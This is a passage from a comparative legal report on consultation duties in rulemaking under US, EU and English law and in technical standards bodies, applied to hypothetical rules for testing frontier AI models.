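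This doctrine resembles the English rulings in *Law Society*, on the analysis of legal-aid costs, and *Eisai*, on the drug-appraisal spreadsheet, but its legal basis is less secure. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the D.C. Circuit had agreed with environmental groups that the procedures behind a rule on nuclear waste were inadequate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that section 553 sets the most procedure that courts may normally require of agencies, although agencies are free to offer more.

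Brett Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge and now a Supreme Court justice, relied on that decision in a separate opinion in the radio case. He thought that disclosing data might be good policy, but that *Portland Cement* was inconsistent with the statute's text. Defenders of the doctrine answer that it only interprets that text, because people have no real opportunity to submit data or arguments if they can't see what they are arguing against.

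Both sides can draw on a later statute, a 1977 law that required the EPA to put the data behind its major air-pollution rules in a public file. Congress may have been confirming what section 553 already meant, or it may have added an express provision because it thought section 553 didn't go that far. The Supreme Court has not settled the question, and the D.C. Circuit continues to apply the doctrine. A regulator that sets a threshold from trial runs of a model test is therefore safer assuming that commenters are entitled to see the results and the method.

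### When a change needs a new notice

American courts ask whether the final rule is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. A change from the proposal passes this test if a careful reader of the notice should have realised that the agency might make it, and so should have commented on it.

*Chocolate Manufacturers Association v Block* (1985) concerned the Department of Agriculture's revision of the list of foods supplied by a nutrition programme for mothers and young children. The department raised concerns about sugar in cereals and fruit juice, but its draft left flavoured milk on the list. It removed flavoured milk after some commenters objected. An appeals court held that the department had given chocolate makers no reason to defend flavoured milk, since it had not proposed to remove it, and that other people's comments did not count as notice from the department.

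An agency can lawfully reverse its proposal completely, however. The Labor Department proposed to end an exemption for certain home-care workers from minimum-wage and overtime law, then withdrew the proposal and left the exemption in place. In *Long Island Care at Home v Coke* (2007), the Supreme Court thought this outcome reasonably foreseeable, since an agency that proposes a change may decide against it.

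The English test, at least in the version from the East Kent hospitals case, asks whether the new proposal is fundamentally different from the original. The American test depends more on what the notice led people to expect, so even a change that looks small and technical can fail it. In *CSX Transportation v Surface Transportation Board* (2009), a railway regulator had proposed to let parties to freight price disputes use one year of shipping data, then allowed four. The D.C. Circuit struck down the change because nothing in the notice had suggested that the number of years might change.

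A regulator that proposed having testers make one attempt at each hacking exercise, then adopted a final rule requiring fifty, would run the same risk. It could largely avoid the problem by asking in the notice how many attempts testers should make. American agencies often publish ranges and alternatives for this reason.

### Answering significant comments

The American duty to reply is stronger than the English one. In *Perez v Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments. English common law doesn't generally require a written answer to each important point.

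The D.C. Circuit has treated a comment as significant if it is relevant to the decision and, if correct, would require changing the rule. An agency may need several pages to answer one engineer who shows that a test measures the wrong thing, but only one short reply to ten thousand identical emails expressing dislike. Judges enforce the duty to respond mainly through another part of the Act, which lets them set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. If an agency ignores an important objection, a court may conclude that the agency's reasoning was incomplete.

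*Ohio v EPA* (2024) shows how demanding the duty to answer comments can be. The EPA had made a plan for 23 states to reduce pollution that drifts across state lines. Commenters asked what would happen to the plan's cost calculations if some states left. The EPA added a clause stating that the plan would continue for the remaining states, but did not explain why its emission limits would still make sense. Courts then blocked the steps that had brought 12 states into the plan. The Supreme Court suspended the plan by five votes to four, holding that the challengers were likely to show that the EPA had failed to answer the objection.

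Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, doubted that any commenter had clearly raised the objection the majority relied on, and pointed to signs that the EPA's limits did not depend on how many states took part. Her criticism matters for any agency that receives many comments, because if a court can build a decisive objection out of a few general sentences, officials have to answer arguments that nobody has fully made. The decision was preliminary, made before the lower court had ruled on the merits.

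Models change quickly enough that rules about them can draw similar objections. If a developer commented that a proposed test would stop distinguishing between models once most of them passed it, the agency would have to explain either why the objection is wrong or how it would notice the problem and what it would do next.

### Guidance that works as a rule

Section 553 exempts from notice and comment interpretive rules, in which an agency explains what it thinks existing law means, and general statements of policy, in which it explains how it plans to use its discretion. NIST's voluntary advice on benchmarks is less formal than either. The exemption also applies when an agency changes its mind. In *Perez*, the Labor Department had reversed, without taking comments, its interpretation of whether mortgage-loan officers could receive overtime pay. The Supreme Court held that it was free to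 do so.

The exemption depends on how an agency uses a document, whatever the agency calls it. In *Appalachian Power v EPA* (2000), a regulation required factories and power stations to monitor their emissions periodically. The EPA later issued guidance telling state permit officials to check whether existing monitoring was good enough and to require more where it was not. The document ended with a standard disclaimer that it was only guidance, but the D.C. Circuit set the document aside because EPA officials were treating it as binding and states had reason to expect trouble over permits that did not follow it. The agency had in effect changed the regulation without notice and comment.

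This reasoning could apply to frontier AI. Suppose a regulation requires "adequate testing" before release, and the regulator later publishes guidance naming five benchmarks with a passing score for each. If its staff object to every release that falls short, developers have a good argument that the guidance is a rule. That argument would be weak if staff routinely accepted other evidence. In *National Mining Association v McCarthy* (2014), the D.C. Circuit let EPA guidance on mining permits stand because it imposed no legal obligation and left state officials free to depart from it. The court gave most weight to a document's actual legal effect. Practical pressure alone, such as a developer's wish to stay on good terms with its regulator, may therefore not be enough to make guidance a rule.

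The confidential pass marks in *Bloomsbury* raised a similar problem in England.

### Good cause and the April 2025 memorandum

An agency may skip notice and comment when it finds good cause that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must publish the finding with brief reasons. Courts have generally treated this as an emergency power. Hart-Curran and Kranz quote a 1947 official manual whose example was an air-safety rule issued straight after an accident investigation. A regulator that discovered an easy way to make released models help with a biological weapon might have a comparable case, at least for a temporary rule. A general claim that AI develops quickly would be much weaker, because it would justify skipping comments on nearly every AI rule. Federal appeals courts disagree about how closely to examine an agency's finding, according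 to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*.

Agencies that invoke good cause often issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and invite comments afterwards. The agency is then supposed to answer them in a final version. But a 2020 study by Dan Bosch of the American Action Forum, a think tank, found that about 60 per cent of the interim rules issued since the early 1990s had never been replaced by a final version.

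Comments taken after a rule takes effect are a weaker safeguard, even when the agency reads them, because companies have already adjusted to the rule. Judicial review may also come too late. In July 2025 the EPA extended deadlines for controlling methane from oil and gas sites without first taking comments, and environmental groups sued. The EPA issued a final rule in December, before the D.C. Circuit had ruled on whether the agency had good cause to skip comments, and the court dismissed the case as moot. In a parallel case about iron and steel plants, the court combined the challenges to the interim and final rules and heard argument in May 2026.

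President Trump has tried to extend the good-cause exception to cover repeals. In a memorandum of 9 April 2025, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, he told agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without notice and comment where this was consistent with the exception. He argued that keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal. He listed ten decisions for agencies to check their rules against first, including *Ohio v EPA*, which the government lost for failing to answer comments.

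The argument has some force if a court has already struck down the rule itself, since the agency then has nothing left to decide. It is harder to accept if officials themselves conclude that an older rule conflicts with a recent judgment about something else. Hart-Curran and Kranz point out that the agency then usually still has choices. It might amend the rule or repeal only part of it, and comments would help it decide. They also cite a 1982 D.C. Circuit decision that required notice and comment for a repeal even though the original rule was defective.

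By June 2026 few agencies had used the new argument, and Hart-Curran and Kranz report no judgment that settles whether it is valid. Judges have ruled on related claims:

- In *Humana v Becerra* (2025), a federal court in Texas rejected the government's argument that it did not have to take comments on a new interpretation of a statute.
- In December 2025 a court in Massachusetts held that agencies could not justify a pause in wind-energy permits just by pointing to the President's order. That case was about the agencies' reasons, but the same logic would apply to an agency that skipped comments because the President told it to.
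- In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v Bessent* (2026), the D.C. Circuit excused a thin explanation for a change of position because it agreed that the law left the agency no discretion. This decision helps the government, though perhaps only where the law allows a single answer.

Agencies relied on good cause to skip notice and comment well before 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies published no proposal for about 35 per cent of major rules and 44 per cent of other rules between 2003 and 2010. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which about 31 per cent of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 had skipped notice and comment. The two counts may use different definitions, and many of the rules were routine. The kinds of rules that agencies now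 exempt, and the reasons they give, are stronger evidence of change.

### National security, contracts and the Defense Production Act

Section 553 does not apply to the extent that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function. An agency might invoke this exemption for a model test about weapons or foreign cyberattacks, but courts have been wary of broad claims. In February 2026 the Justice Department changed the immigration appeals process without prior comment, relying partly on the foreign affairs exemption. A federal court in Washington held in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v Executive Office for Immigration Review* that the government's theory would cover practically any immigration rule. It struck down most of the disputed changes, and the government has appealed. By the same reasoning, a rule on commercial AI models probably isn't exempt just because the models could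 affect national security. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, however, directly exempts export controls from section 553.

Rules about government contracts and grants are also exempt from section 553, although separate procurement law requires comments on many contracting rules. From 1971 the Department of Health and Human Services had a policy of consulting on exempt rules anyway, but it dropped the policy in March 2025. In England, such a long practice might have given people a legitimate expectation of consultation. American law has no close equivalent, so a federal agency can usually stop offering voluntary consultation when it likes.

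The exemption most specific to AI is in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. The Act was the basis for a 2024 federal proposal to make frontier developers report their test results. Section 709, codified as *Public participation in rulemaking*, exempts regulations under the Act from section 553 but requires another procedure. The agency must publish the regulation, allow at least 30 days for comment, consider all comments received in that period, and publish written responses with the final regulation.

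In one respect this gives commenters more than the ordinary procedure, since section 553 sets no minimum comment period. An agency may waive these requirements if urgent and compelling circumstances make compliance impracticable, but only for a temporary regulation, and it must still take comments for 30 days before making the regulation final. Congress added these protections in 1992. Before then, an agency had to state that it had consulted industry representatives, including trade associations, or explain why it could not. The regulation remained valid even if that statement was false.

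Section 709 of the Defense Production Act is temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions that are not. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the text of a stopgap funding bill, moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law on 2 September. An agency that wants to use the Act for model testing therefore needs to track both the expiry date and the comment deadline.

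### New York and California

State agencies follow state procedure acts, which specify more of the details. New York requires at least 60 days for comment on a proposed rule and another 45 if the agency revises it substantially. When it adopts the rule, the agency must publish an assessment of the comments, including its reasons for rejecting significant alternatives. These duties would ordinarily apply to rules made under the RAISE Act. An agency can adopt an emergency rule at once to protect public health, safety or general welfare. The rule lasts up to 90 days, and the agency can renew it for up to 60 days at a time.

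California requires a public comment period of at least 45 days. If the agency then makes a substantial change that the original notice could have led people to expect, it must allow 15 more days for comment. A change that goes beyond the notice requires a new 45-day period. The agency must summarise and answer every relevant objection or recommendation, though it may group repetitive ones. Emergency rules usually require five working days' notice and last 180 days, with up to two extensions of 90 days each. California also forbids agencies to enforce "underground regulations", which are guidelines or manuals that work as rules but have not gone through the required procedure. This ban would likely cover a secret pass mark for AI models.

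The 15-day comment round would suit a model test better than either federal option, which are to start again or to hope that a court finds the change foreseeable. If an agency revised the number of attempts in the test, people could comment on that change without the agency reopening the whole rule.

### English and American answers compared

American federal law puts less weight than English law on whether officials were open to persuasion, and more on their written response to comments. An American agency may have decided what it wants long before it publishes the notice, but it has to defend the decision in writing against the best objections it receives, whereas an English body that consults early and honestly can leave some good points unanswered in its published response.

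| Question | English law | American federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Can the body still be persuaded? | It must consult on a specific proposal before making up its mind. | A challenger must prove an "unalterably closed mind" on a critical matter. |
| Has it explained enough? | It must give its reasons and enough information for an intelligent reply. | It must give the substance of the rule or the issues. The D.C. Circuit also requires the technical data behind it. |
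| Is there enough time? | There is no fixed minimum. The answer depends on the proposal and on who has to reply. | Section 553 has no minimum. Agencies commonly allow 30 or 60 days. |
| Has it weighed the replies? | It must consider their substance with an open mind. | It must answer significant comments in writing. |

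## European Union law on consulting before general rules are made

A company has a right to be heard before the European Commission fines it, but not before the EU makes a new rule that it must obey, even if the rule will cost it more than the fine would. The Commission proposes EU legislation and makes detailed rules under it. It consults often, but mostly to follow its own guidelines or a clause in a particular law.

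### Individual decisions and general rules

The distinction between individual decisions and general rules comes from judgments of the EU's Court of Justice and the General Court below it. In *Transocean Marine Paint* (1974), the Commission had renewed a group of paint makers' exemption from competition law but attached a condition without giving them a proper chance to discuss it. The Court of Justice annulled the condition, holding that people must be able to make their views known before a public authority takes a decision that perceptibly affects their interests. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights now guarantees this, but only before an "individual measure".

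Providers of general-purpose AI models have this right when they face a fine, which under the European Commission's *Article 101* can reach 3 per cent of global annual turnover. The Commission must give them time to answer its preliminary findings and, on request, access to its file, subject to limits that protect confidential material.

In *Atlanta* (1999), fruit importers complained that the EU had not heard them before introducing common rules on banana imports. The Court of Justice held that the right to be heard does not extend to law-making, and that the legislature had to consult only those whom the relevant treaty article required it to consult. In *AJD Tuna* (2011), the Court applied the same approach to a regulation that the Commission had made on its own, which closed the bluefin tuna season early for some vessels. It held that Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights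 does not cover the making of general measures.

A company usually has no right to be heard before the EU makes a general rule, even if the rule affects it much more than others. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), Pfizer challenged an EU ban on the use in animal feed of an antibiotic that only it manufactured. The General Court held that Pfizer could sue because the ban affected it individually, but that it had no right to be heard beforehand. Anti-dumping duties are the main exception, because the EU imposes them after investigating particular exporters. In *Al-Jubail* (1991), the Court of Justice annulled such duties because the exporters had not had a fair chance to respond. A testing rule that applied above a compute threshold would probably count as general, like the feed ban, even if only five developers had crossed the threshold.

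An elected parliament usually votes on legislation, which partly substitutes for a hearing. That justification is weaker for the Commission's own regulations, but in *AJD Tuna* the Court of Justice still did not require a hearing.

### What the treaties require

Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to "carry out broad consultations with parties concerned". The duty is vague. It sets no minimum consultation period and does not require the Commission to respond to the comments it receives.

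Protocol 2 to the treaties, which concerns the limits of EU action, requires the Commission to consult widely before it proposes legislation. In cases of exceptional urgency it may skip the consultation, but must give its reasons in the proposal. The protocol covers only legislative acts, so it does not apply to Commission regulations, guidelines or codes of practice, where a test for frontier models is more likely to appear.

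Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires every legal act to state the reasons for it. The standard is low for general measures. Since *Beus* (1968), the Court of Justice has accepted a preamble that describes the general situation behind the measure and its general aims. If commenters argued that a proposed hacking test could not distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, the Commission could probably adopt the test without mentioning the objection, whereas an American agency would risk losing in court if it did the same.

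An EU institution runs a greater legal risk by overlooking evidence than by failing to answer a comment. The EU once reformed its cotton subsidies using a study that left out some of the growers' labour costs. In *Spain v Council* (2006), the Court annulled the new scheme because the Council, which represents the member states' governments, could not show that it had considered all the relevant factors. A developer challenging a testing rule may therefore do better to argue that the Commission ignored important data than that it failed to consult.

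However, the Court does not insist on an impact assessment, a formal study of the likely effects of a proposal and its alternatives. *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019) concerned tighter gun controls that the Commission had proposed without one, within days of the Paris attacks of November 2015. The Court upheld the law because the legislature had enough information from other sources.

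Private parties also struggle to get into court. Member states can challenge any binding EU act, but a company bringing a direct challenge to a Commission regulation must show that the regulation affects it directly and either affects it individually or needs no implementing measures. Hospital managers worried about AI-assisted hacking would seldom qualify.

### The Better Regulation guidelines

Most of the practical detail is in the Commission's Better Regulation guidelines, whose 2021 version provides for 12 weeks of public consultation on major initiatives. It allows four weeks for a call for evidence, an early notice in which the Commission describes a problem and asks for information. People also normally get four weeks to comment on draft implementing and delegated acts. The Commission uses implementing acts to set uniform conditions for applying a law, and delegated acts to supplement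 or amend a law's less essential parts. The 2026 consultation on the rules for evaluating AI models lasted four weeks. The Commission can make exceptions, for example in an emergency or where it has no real choice about the content.

The Commission maintains that its Better Regulation guidelines are not binding, and they include a statement to that effect. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) takes the stricter view that an institution limits its own discretion when it publishes rules for itself. It relies on *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of pipe manufacturers. The analogy is imperfect because the guidelines in that case determined fines for particular companies, whereas the Better Regulation guidelines govern how the Commission prepares general policy. A consultee who was given two weeks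 to respond instead of four would have reasonable grounds for complaint, but it is uncertain whether they would win in court.

### Proposals that the Commission called urgent

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions. She can criticise what they do but cannot annul it. Her 2025 recommendation dealt with three cases, which covered four legislative proposals. The Commission had dispensed with impact assessments and public consultations in each case because it considered the matter urgent:

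- In November 2023 it proposed two laws against migrant smuggling. It cited an upward trend in migration and an urgent need to improve the support that Europol, the EU's police agency, gives to national authorities.
- In March 2024, during widespread protests by farmers, it proposed to loosen environmental conditions in agricultural policy.
- In February 2025 it proposed to reduce companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check for harm in their supply chains. It argued that Europe's competitiveness was at stake and that demanding reporting duties would soon apply.

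The European Ombudsman accepted that the Commission needs some freedom to decide what is urgent. But the guidelines did not define "urgent", and the Commission interpreted it so broadly that anything could qualify if its political leaders decided it was urgent. The Commission had kept poor records of its decisions to grant exemptions. For the farming and sustainability proposals, it had not sought a broad and balanced range of views. It had also given its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability draft. The Ombudsman found that these and other shortcomings together amounted to maladministration.

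The Commission had also been slow to publish its evidence. When it skips an impact assessment, it is supposed to issue an analytical document instead. According to the complainants, the one on farming appeared more than nine months after the proposal, when the law had been in place for seven months.

According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), the Commission replied in February 2026 that it had objective reasons for acting urgently in all three cases, but it promised to record and explain future exemptions and to publish analytical documents within three months of a proposal. This deadline may not help much. The farming law passed 59 days after the Commission proposed it, so a document that met the deadline could still have arrived too late for the debate.

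In April 2026 the Commission listed the factors it would consider in judging urgency: actual or expected crises, the consequences of waiting, legal deadlines and the political context. The European Ombudsman found the last factor too vague and feared that urgent law-making could become the norm. The first two are also broad for AI, since officials could invoke them whenever a more capable model appeared.

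The Commission also said that in urgent cases it would involve people mainly through calls for evidence. Anjinho doubted that this was enough, because a call for evidence comes at the beginning, when the Commission has revealed little about its options. She thought people should also be able to comment on its preferred options once it has worked them out. English judges reached a similar conclusion in *Greenpeace*, the nuclear power case. Anjinho closed the inquiries on 23 June 2026 without deciding whether the promised changes would be enough, because the Commission had not finished revising its guidelines.

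### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act has its own consultation clauses, which differ from one instrument to another. If the Act says the Commission "shall" consult somebody before making a binding rule, a court can annul a rule made without that consultation, but if it says "may", not consulting is not in itself unlawful. The AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed several of these clauses from 27 July 2026.

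The strictest procedure applies to implementing acts. Under Articles 92 and 101, the Commission "shall" adopt these acts on how it evaluates models and how it conducts proceedings that may lead to fines. For both, it must use the examination procedure, in which a committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft. A qualified majority against the draft blocks it, although the Commission can amend the text or go to an appeal committee. The courts enforce this procedure closely. In *Tilly-Sabco* (2017), the Court of Justice annulled a regulation on export subsidies for frozen chicken because the Commission had shown the committee the draft only during the meeting itself, which did not give members the required time to study it.

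The public has no equivalent protection. The European Commission made a single regulation to meet both duties. *Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that national officials would discuss the procedures on 15 December 2025. The public first saw a draft about three months later. The public comments included *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), submitted on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give a regulation's reasons, the Commission recorded that the measures followed the committee's opinion but did not mention the public comments.

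The Commission can use delegated acts to decide which models face the heaviest duties. Article 51 requires it to use them, when necessary, to update the compute threshold and supplement the benchmarks and indicators for identifying these models. Article 97 requires it to first consult experts chosen by each member state, and failing to do so would give a challenger a strong ground for annulment. The European Parliament and Council can each block a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by three months. No clause gives developers or the public a comparable right, though the guidelines normally allow them four weeks to comment.

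For technical standards, the Act does require the Commission to consult people outside governments. When it prepares a request for a European standard under Article 40, it "shall" consult relevant stakeholders, including an advisory forum, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which has one representative from each member state. A standards request is a formal decision, so a member state could probably challenge one issued without these consultations. The Omnibus obliges the Commission to request further standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices, but not for general-purpose models.

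If no suitable standard is available, the Commission may write a substitute, called a common specification, under Article 41. Companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission must consult the advisory forum while drafting the specification and then put it through the examination procedure. In *Angelopharm* (1994), the Court of Justice struck down a ban on a cosmetic ingredient because the Commission had not consulted the scientific committee that the law provided for. The Court would probably treat a failure to consult the forum in the same way.

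Article 67 requires the forum to represent a balanced selection of industry, smaller companies, civil society and academia, though the Commission appoints its members. On most other subjects, the Commission may ask for the forum's opinion but does not have to. Under Article 68, the scientific panel must advise the AI Office, including on benchmarks and methods for evaluating models, but the Commission likewise has no general duty to consult it before making a rule. If the Commission does ask and then rejects the advice, *Pfizer* could also be important, because the General Court held there that institutions which depart from their expert committee's opinion must give reasons of comparable scientific weight.

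Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on a list of topics, which is not exhaustive and does not mention general-purpose models. Since the Omnibus, the Commission "shall involve the Board" when it issues guidelines. It must also pay particular attention to the needs of smaller companies, local public authorities and the sectors most affected, but this does not oblige it to ask for their views. A developer could not easily challenge the guidelines in court either. In *FBF* (2021), the Court of Justice held that nobody can bring a direct action to annul non-binding guidelines, although a national court hearing a related dispute may ask the Court of Justice whether they are valid.

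Codes of practice have the weakest consultation clause. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office "shall" encourage and facilitate the codes, but it "may" invite model providers and national authorities to help draft them. Civil society groups, academics and others "may" support the process. Those the Office leaves out have no clear right to sue over their exclusion, but they can complain to the European Ombudsman, as critics of the first code did.

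Until July 2026 the Commission could also approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Omnibus removed this power. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that formal approval was unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of compliance. The Commission must now take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it assesses whether a code covers the providers' duties, and must publish its assessment.

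The argument is sound on legal force, but providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. Formal approval would have required a committee vote and, under the guidelines, normally four weeks of public comment. The Commission could now accept a code containing a new hacking test without a vote or public comment.

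## Consultation rules of the bodies that write technical standards

Private associations of national standards bodies write many of the most widely used technical standards. Anyone who wants to change a draft European standard usually writes to the standards body in their own country, which decides whether to pass the comment on.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write global standards and share a committee on AI. In Europe, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, do similar work and sometimes adopt ISO and IEC texts. Their members are national bodies such as the British Standards Institution.

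### How a draft becomes a standard

In 2026 ISO and IEC adopted a single set of procedures for the first time. Under these rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), a project starts with a vote, normally lasting 12 weeks, among the countries that take part in the relevant committee. Two-thirds of those voting must approve the project, and at least four or five must also nominate experts, who form a working group and write a draft.

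The committee's members then receive this text as a committee draft and have 8 to 16 weeks to comment. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree, but shouldn't if skipping it could compromise consensus or quality.

At the enquiry stage, every national body has 12 weeks to vote and comment. National bodies commonly invite comments from the public in their own countries during this period, although the ISO and IEC rules for this stage address only the national bodies. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The working group then reviews the comments. If it makes technical changes, the new text goes to either a six-week final vote or an eight-week second enquiry vote. Comments sent with the final vote are held for the next revision, because nobody may make technical changes at that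 stage.

CEN and CENELEC use a shorter sequence, set out in their *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026). Once the committee agrees on a draft, the members distribute it for public comment and vote on it. The committee must decide what to do about each comment, and should make it as easy as possible for commenters to join any meeting held to resolve the comments. The final text then goes to a Formal Vote. In CEN, approval requires 55 per cent of the votes, from countries with at least 65 per cent of the population of all those voting.

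| Stage | ISO and IEC | CEN and CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks, but the chair may omit it | Drafts circulate inside the committee for no fixed period |
| Public enquiry | 12 weeks | 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks before it opens |
| Resolution of comments | A report on every comment within 12 weeks | A decision on every comment, with no fixed deadline |
| Final vote | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
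| Appeal | National bodies only, within 8 weeks of a decision | Under a separate appeal policy |

Before the enquiry, committees work by consensus. Both systems define this as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and nobody has a veto. At ISO and IEC, the committee's leaders judge whether an objection counts as sustained opposition and whether the group behind it is important. If they can't resolve the objection, they record it and continue the work.

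An appeal at ISO or IEC goes to a higher body inside the organisation. An appeal about a draft must raise a question of principle or show that the text could harm the organisation's reputation. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, including the final vote, so members may approve a standard before the appeal is decided. A hospital that thinks a test standard is unsafe cannot appeal directly and must persuade its national body to appeal.

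### American rules and the WTO code

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American standards. Its Essential Requirements, the conditions for accreditation, set comment periods of 30, 45 or 60 days, depending on how easily people can get the draft. The drafting organisation must try to resolve every objection, give each unsatisfied objector written reasons and tell them they can appeal. It must also invite comments on any substantive change it makes. Anyone directly and materially affected by the standard may appeal over a procedural failure. ANSI also expects a balance of interests, and for safety standards no single category, such as manufacturers, should normally hold more than a third of the seats.

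Circular A-119, a White House budget office policy last revised in 2016, tells federal agencies how to implement a 1995 law that requires them to use standards from consensus bodies unless this would be unlawful or impractical. The circular describes such a body as open and balanced, with due process, consensus and an appeals procedure. Participants must have "sufficient time" to review drafts, but the circular sets no number of days. It also states that it creates no new grounds for judicial review, so a commenter can't sue an agency merely for choosing a standard from a body that didn't meet these criteria.

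The World Trade Organization's code of good practice, an annex to its agreement on technical barriers to trade, requires the national and regional standards bodies that accept it to allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft and to take those comments into account. They may shorten the period only for urgent problems of safety, health or the environment. A newly discovered way to make AI models help with a biological weapon would probably qualify, but an approaching legal deadline would not. A body has to reply only to comments that arrive through another standards body that has accepted the code, according to a WTO paper that compares the code with an ISO/IEC guide.

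### The procedures and the four requirements

Standards bodies consult the public late, through an enquiry that may open after experts have negotiated the text for years. The committee can still change the draft then, so the proposal is formative in the legal sense. But the procedures give the committee a reason not to change it. If the draft passes the enquiry vote, the committee can publish it at once if it accepts no technical changes, but must hold another vote if it accepts even one.

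People consulted on a standard see the entire draft, which is more than the four-week call for evidence in EU law gives them or the American statute strictly requires. They usually learn less about the reasons for it, because none of these procedures obliges a committee to publish the data behind a draft or the options it rejected. Haringey council lost in *Moseley* because it failed to mention the options it had rejected, and the rule in *Portland Cement* requires American agencies to disclose the data behind their proposals. If a committee decided that testers should make one attempt at each hacking exercise, an outsider might never learn that some members had argued for fifty.

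The procedures are stricter on time than English and American law. Neither legal system has a fixed general minimum, and most American comment periods are shorter than 12 weeks. Members of the public get somewhat less than the full 12 weeks, because the national body needs part of that time to sort comments and agree a position.

The written rules on replying to comments are stricter than any of the public law described so far. American agencies have to answer only significant comments, and the EU institutions have to answer almost none when they make general rules. ISO and IEC committees must respond to every comment they receive, and their report on the enquiry must reproduce each one with the secretariat's observations. However, the report goes to the national bodies, and a national body may not have passed on a comment that a hospital or security firm sent it. ANSI's procedure protects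 individual commenters better because the objector gets an answer directly.

### Whether courts can enforce these duties

*James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) arose after crushed stone used under a youth centre in Dublin swelled and damaged the building. The dispute depended partly on a European standard for such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it had power to interpret that standard. The Court of Justice held that it did, because a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal. It stressed that the Commission requests these standards, monitors their development and decides whether to publish the references.

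In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, which standards bodies sell. The Court of Justice held that people must be able to read the law that applies to them, and that the public interest in this outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests.

Neither judgment specifies whom a standards body must consult. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies business lobbying, argues that the drafting should be open too, and complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about secrecy in the writing of AI standards. In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail, but argued that a draft has no legal effect and is therefore not yet EU law. It added that it must refuse access to minutes and preparatory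 papers because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission's reading fits the facts of both cases, which concerned finished standards. Under that reading, people gain a right to free copies only when it is too late to influence the text. Until then, they depend on whatever access their national body offers during the enquiry.

Regulation 1025/2012, the EU law on standardisation, imposes some duties directly on the standards bodies. Article 5 requires them to "encourage and facilitate" the participation of small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, but it reserves no seats for them. Article 4 requires the standards bodies to answer comments from one another and from the Commission. In its report for 2025, CEN (2025) accordingly recorded that it had replied to other standards bodies, the Commission and the secretariat of the European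 Free Trade Association, but it did not list members of the public.

A dissatisfied commenter would also find it hard to sue. The EU courts review the acts of EU institutions, but CEN and CENELEC are private associations. The Commission's decision to publish a reference to a standard is an EU act, but strict rules limit which private parties can challenge it. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object that a harmonised standard does not satisfy the law it supports, but that objection concerns the standard's content, not how the committee treated comments. Legislators have had more success in changing the procedures. CEN's *Voting policy* attributes its current voting rules on Commission-requested standards to a 2022 amendment of the regulation.

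In the United States, a private standard gains legal force mainly when an agency incorporates it by reference, which means naming the standard in a regulation instead of copying out its text. The agency must normally put this choice through notice and comment, so people who had no say in the standards committee can still give their views. The regulation covers only the edition it names. If the committee later replaces an outdated hacking benchmark, the old one remains legally binding until the agency amends the regulation.

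American law guarantees less access. Under a federal statute, an incorporated standard counts as published if it is "reasonably available" to the people it affects, and agencies have accepted paid copies and reading rooms as meeting this test. In *ASTM v Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that a non-profit organisation could post incorporated standards online without infringing copyright. This lets volunteers provide the standards for free but doesn't require the agency to do so, whereas the European ruling was against the Commission itself.

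### The European AI standards and the October 2025 decision

The EU's AI Act has put unusual pressure on this system. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems, and in 2025 it updated the request to match the final Act.

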